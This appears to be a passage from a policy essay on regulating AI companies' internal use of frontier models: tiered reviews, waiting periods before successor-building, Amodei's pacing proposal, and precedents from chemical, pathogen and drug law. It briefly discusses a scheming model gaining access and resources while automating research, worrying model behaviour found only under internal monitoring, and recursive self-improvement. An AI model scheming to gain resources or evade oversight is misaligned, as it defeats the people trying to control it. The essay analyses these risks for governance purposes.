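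Some work would still fit more than one tier. An agent that speeds up the company's data-processing software helps both the product and the successor model. Putting accounts used for both purposes in the stricter tier would encourage the developer to separate them. But if a sealed experiment shows that a new training method works, the researchers will remember it, regardless of any rule on outputs. The regulator could require the developer to keep the method out of its next large training run until the review ends, and could check that run's records, but it could not stop people from planning around what they had learned.

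During the 60-day review, a small group should also use the model on realistic tasks under close monitoring, so that the regulator has better evidence than test scores. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour only in monitored internal use, after its 24-hour review had ended.

### Proposals for companies and regulators

Besides the internal team and oversight board described earlier, Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies adopt usage policies that base each employee's level of access on their work, perhaps with security clearance for some. Before internal use, the company would share a document on the system's capabilities and safeguards with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. It would also prepare emergency plans with governments.

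Their two main concerns are that a scheming model could gain access and resources while it automates research, and that a company could use such a model to build up power without anyone outside noticing. They expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company can use its AI to extend its lead. Since any single safeguard may fail, they recommend several that cover different weaknesses.

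The usage policies would fit into all three tiers, because someone has to decide which employee gets which account. The board is a useful internal check, but it can't replace a regulator because the company appoints it. Stix and colleagues also suggest that governments could offer energy or better security in exchange for information. This would give developers a reason to be open that chemical companies mostly lack. However, a government that had promised a company electricity might find it awkward to restrict the company's model.

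Kwon and Casper list options without choosing among them. One is the limit on total running computation mentioned earlier, which would also limit how long a model was exposed to theft before the company complied with the rules. This limit could apply to the sealed experiments in the lowest tier.

They also describe continuous oversight, in which the company keeps records that others can audit and runs monitoring software alongside the system. This suits a model that changes every week, but more oversight is a greater burden, and somebody has to understand the results. They suggest enforcing the rules through fines that scale with revenue, a ban on releasing products until internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. The imaginary developer doesn't plan to release this model, so a release ban would hurt it only if the ban covered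 its other products, but its executives would find personal liability harder to ignore.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that a law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. It might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. They compare this approach with the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly.

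They object to training compute mainly because it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which does better when it uses more computing power to answer a question. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month. Training compute is also hard to define. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, somebody has to decide whether to count the repeated work twice.

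Thresholds raise another problem for internal use. If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, the developer might use it to train a successor below the threshold. A law could cover the successor because of its origins, but officials would then have to decide how much of the discovery came from the model and how much from people. If the law covered the company, they wouldn't need to decide that to know whether the developer had duties.

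A company-wide law could also address risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems. But the regulator would still have to decide which work needs a review. The two approaches can be combined if the company's size determines who must file and the access a model receives determines the tier. The 10^26 threshold could then serve as a rough filter for notices, and the regulator could have the power to ask about smaller models that seem unusually capable.

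### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed something close to the reviewed design. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that developers should slow the growth in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined five principles for a law but still opposed a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

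According to a summary in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would assess a model's risks whenever they started to train it or use it internally. Government or licensed outside testers would examine models and could block internal training as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors do at banks. Companies would also have to show matching progress in safety and security before training or deploying models above certain capability levels.

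The remaining principle is a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts it at 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Without it, a company could start using a new model to develop its successor the day training finished.

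Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These steps show that a company can delay internal use without a legal requirement. They also suggest that companies won't delay for long voluntarily, since Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

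Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, a more serious delay, though nobody knows whether it would be enough. The length of the wait matters less than whether the regulator can refuse approval when it ends. If the model can start work on its successor on day 61 without approval, the company only has to wait.

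### Slower safety research

A waiting period could do harm if it kept the best model from safety researchers. They need to study the new model itself, since an older one may not have the same faults, and a capable model can speed up their work. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding. Two months without that help could leave the company more vulnerable to theft.

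This is a good reason to exempt safety and security work from the wait, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does. The tiered rule would let safety researchers begin in a sealed environment on day 1, but a model there can't search the company's live systems for weaknesses. Security teams would need a separate, fast approval for named systems, with a person checking each change the model proposed.

The exemption would also create a loophole. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves its safety, but also makes it more useful as a product and better at research. A developer could therefore honestly label much of its work on successor models as safety research. Requiring developers to state each project's purpose in advance and keep its results out of frontier training until the review ends would catch the obvious cases. It would also delay some useful safety improvements,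 which is hard to avoid.

### Foreign rivals

American companies can't make Chinese developers wait too. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks US labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the imaginary developer produced three major models a year and waited 75 days after each, the waits would total 225 days a year.

The developer would lose less progress, because it would keep working with its older models. At the earlier speeds of 1.6 and 1.9, it would lose about 36 days a year, so a six-month lead would last about five years if nothing else changed. If every new model doubled the speed of research, the developer would lose about 112 days a year and the lead would disappear in less than two years. The objection is therefore fairly weak if AI speeds up research gradually, but strong if the gains are sudden.

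Amodei answers that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this answer in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Export controls on chips are the obvious example of another way to slow China. A foreign rival could also gain more from stealing an internal model than from a few weeks' delay, so time spent securing the model may protect the lead.

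But the lead may shrink, and a fixed wait in a statute would be hard to change quickly. The regulator could be allowed to shorten the wait for a stated reason and a limited time. Companies would constantly ask for this, probably citing competition with China each time, so the regulator should have to report each decision to Congress. Domestic competition is a separate problem, which a law handles better than a voluntary promise does. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every American developer has to wait, none of them loses its place to another by waiting.

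### Who can afford the rules

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company is shaping regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

This criticism has some merit. A 40-person compliance team would be 2% of the imaginary developer's staff but 20% of a rival with 200 people. Anthropic's own conduct also gives critics reason for suspicion. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a draft bill from the company that would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Safety advocates complained that this would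 make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The charge is weaker against a rule limited to frontier developers. A business that adapts someone else's model for its accounts department would have nothing to file if the law counted only the computation the business added. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. That worry may justify other laws, but making developers wait before building a successor would do little to address it.

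The wait could even help newcomers if the law applied it only to models significantly stronger than any the regulator had already reviewed, because the leader would have to wait and a company catching up would not. If the law instead compared each model with the same company's previous one, newcomers would have to wait too, and Sacks would have a better case. Small frontier developers could also pay lower fees, as small companies do under PPORD.

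In September, Sacks argued that safety was the developers' own responsibility and said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic," in an interview carried by CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. But if a company's self-interest makes the regulations it proposes suspect, it also makes self-regulation suspect, and outsiders can at least read and amend a bill.

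### Whether officials could do the job

A regulator that doesn't understand the models might approve everything or block things for bad reasons, and either would be worse than an explicit exemption. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government. With too little time and information, EPA granted hundreds of exemptions for PFAS, few of which have been withdrawn.

The workload would at least be small. If ten developers each submitted three models a year for a 60-day review, about five reviews would be under way at any time:

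30 × 60 ÷ 365 ≈ 4.9

With eight people on each, the regulator would need about 40 reviewers. That is a small number for a government agency, but many of the people who could do the work are employed by the companies they would review, at salaries the government can't match.

Private evaluators could fill some of the gap, but a company that picks and pays its evaluator will prefer a lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory independent evaluation, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent this "evaluator shopping". Another developer's blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) discusses, would strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation so that it could evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement.

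None of this would be ready on the day a law passed. The notified tier could start first, since clerks can check whether a notice is complete, and the early notices would show the regulator what expertise it needed. The reviewed tier should start once the regulator has enough staff, with a deadline set in the statute. Until then, successor-building would have to go through the notified tier, with outside evaluators and the regulator able to add conditions. This is a concession, because the most dangerous work would have the weaker check for a year or more.

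The effect of a regulator's failure to respond should also depend on the tier. An overworked agency can leave a 14-day notice unanswered because it can add conditions later. For successor-building, automatic approval would defeat the purpose of the review, so the developer should have to wait for an answer. In return, the law could limit the agency to one extension of perhaps 30 days, after which the developer could ask a court to order a decision.

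### Pathogens and drug trials

Some other industries may offer better precedents than chemicals. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for drugs, medical devices, experimental aircraft and nuclear reactor research, among others. They paid most attention to pathogens and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they thought were most like AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

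An American laboratory must register with the federal government before possessing certain dangerous pathogens, and the people with access must pass a background check. Registration is required for possession alone, which matters for AI because thieves can steal a model that nobody is using. TSCA's research exemption has no such requirements. An AI law should require similar background checks for anyone who can copy the weights of a model in the reviewed tier, and should require the developer to report a theft immediately, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

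Drug trials are a better guide to widening access. An American drug company generally waits 30 days after filing its trial plan before giving anyone the drug. It normally starts with a small group and moves to larger ones as results come in. The imaginary developer could similarly give its model to 20 testers, then 200 staff, then all 2,000, reporting to the regulator before each step. One difference is that trial volunteers agree to bear the risk, whereas an AI agent might affect strangers who never agreed to take part.

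Both systems would be too burdensome to apply to every experiment. Pathogen registration also depends on a list of known dangerous organisms, and nobody could have put the imaginary model on such a list before its developer trained and tested it. Chemical law was written for substances that nobody has studied yet, so it is the better guide to the lowest tier and the first notice. An AI law would do better to copy its rules on weight theft and successor-building from the pathogen and drug systems, which are stronger precedents there.
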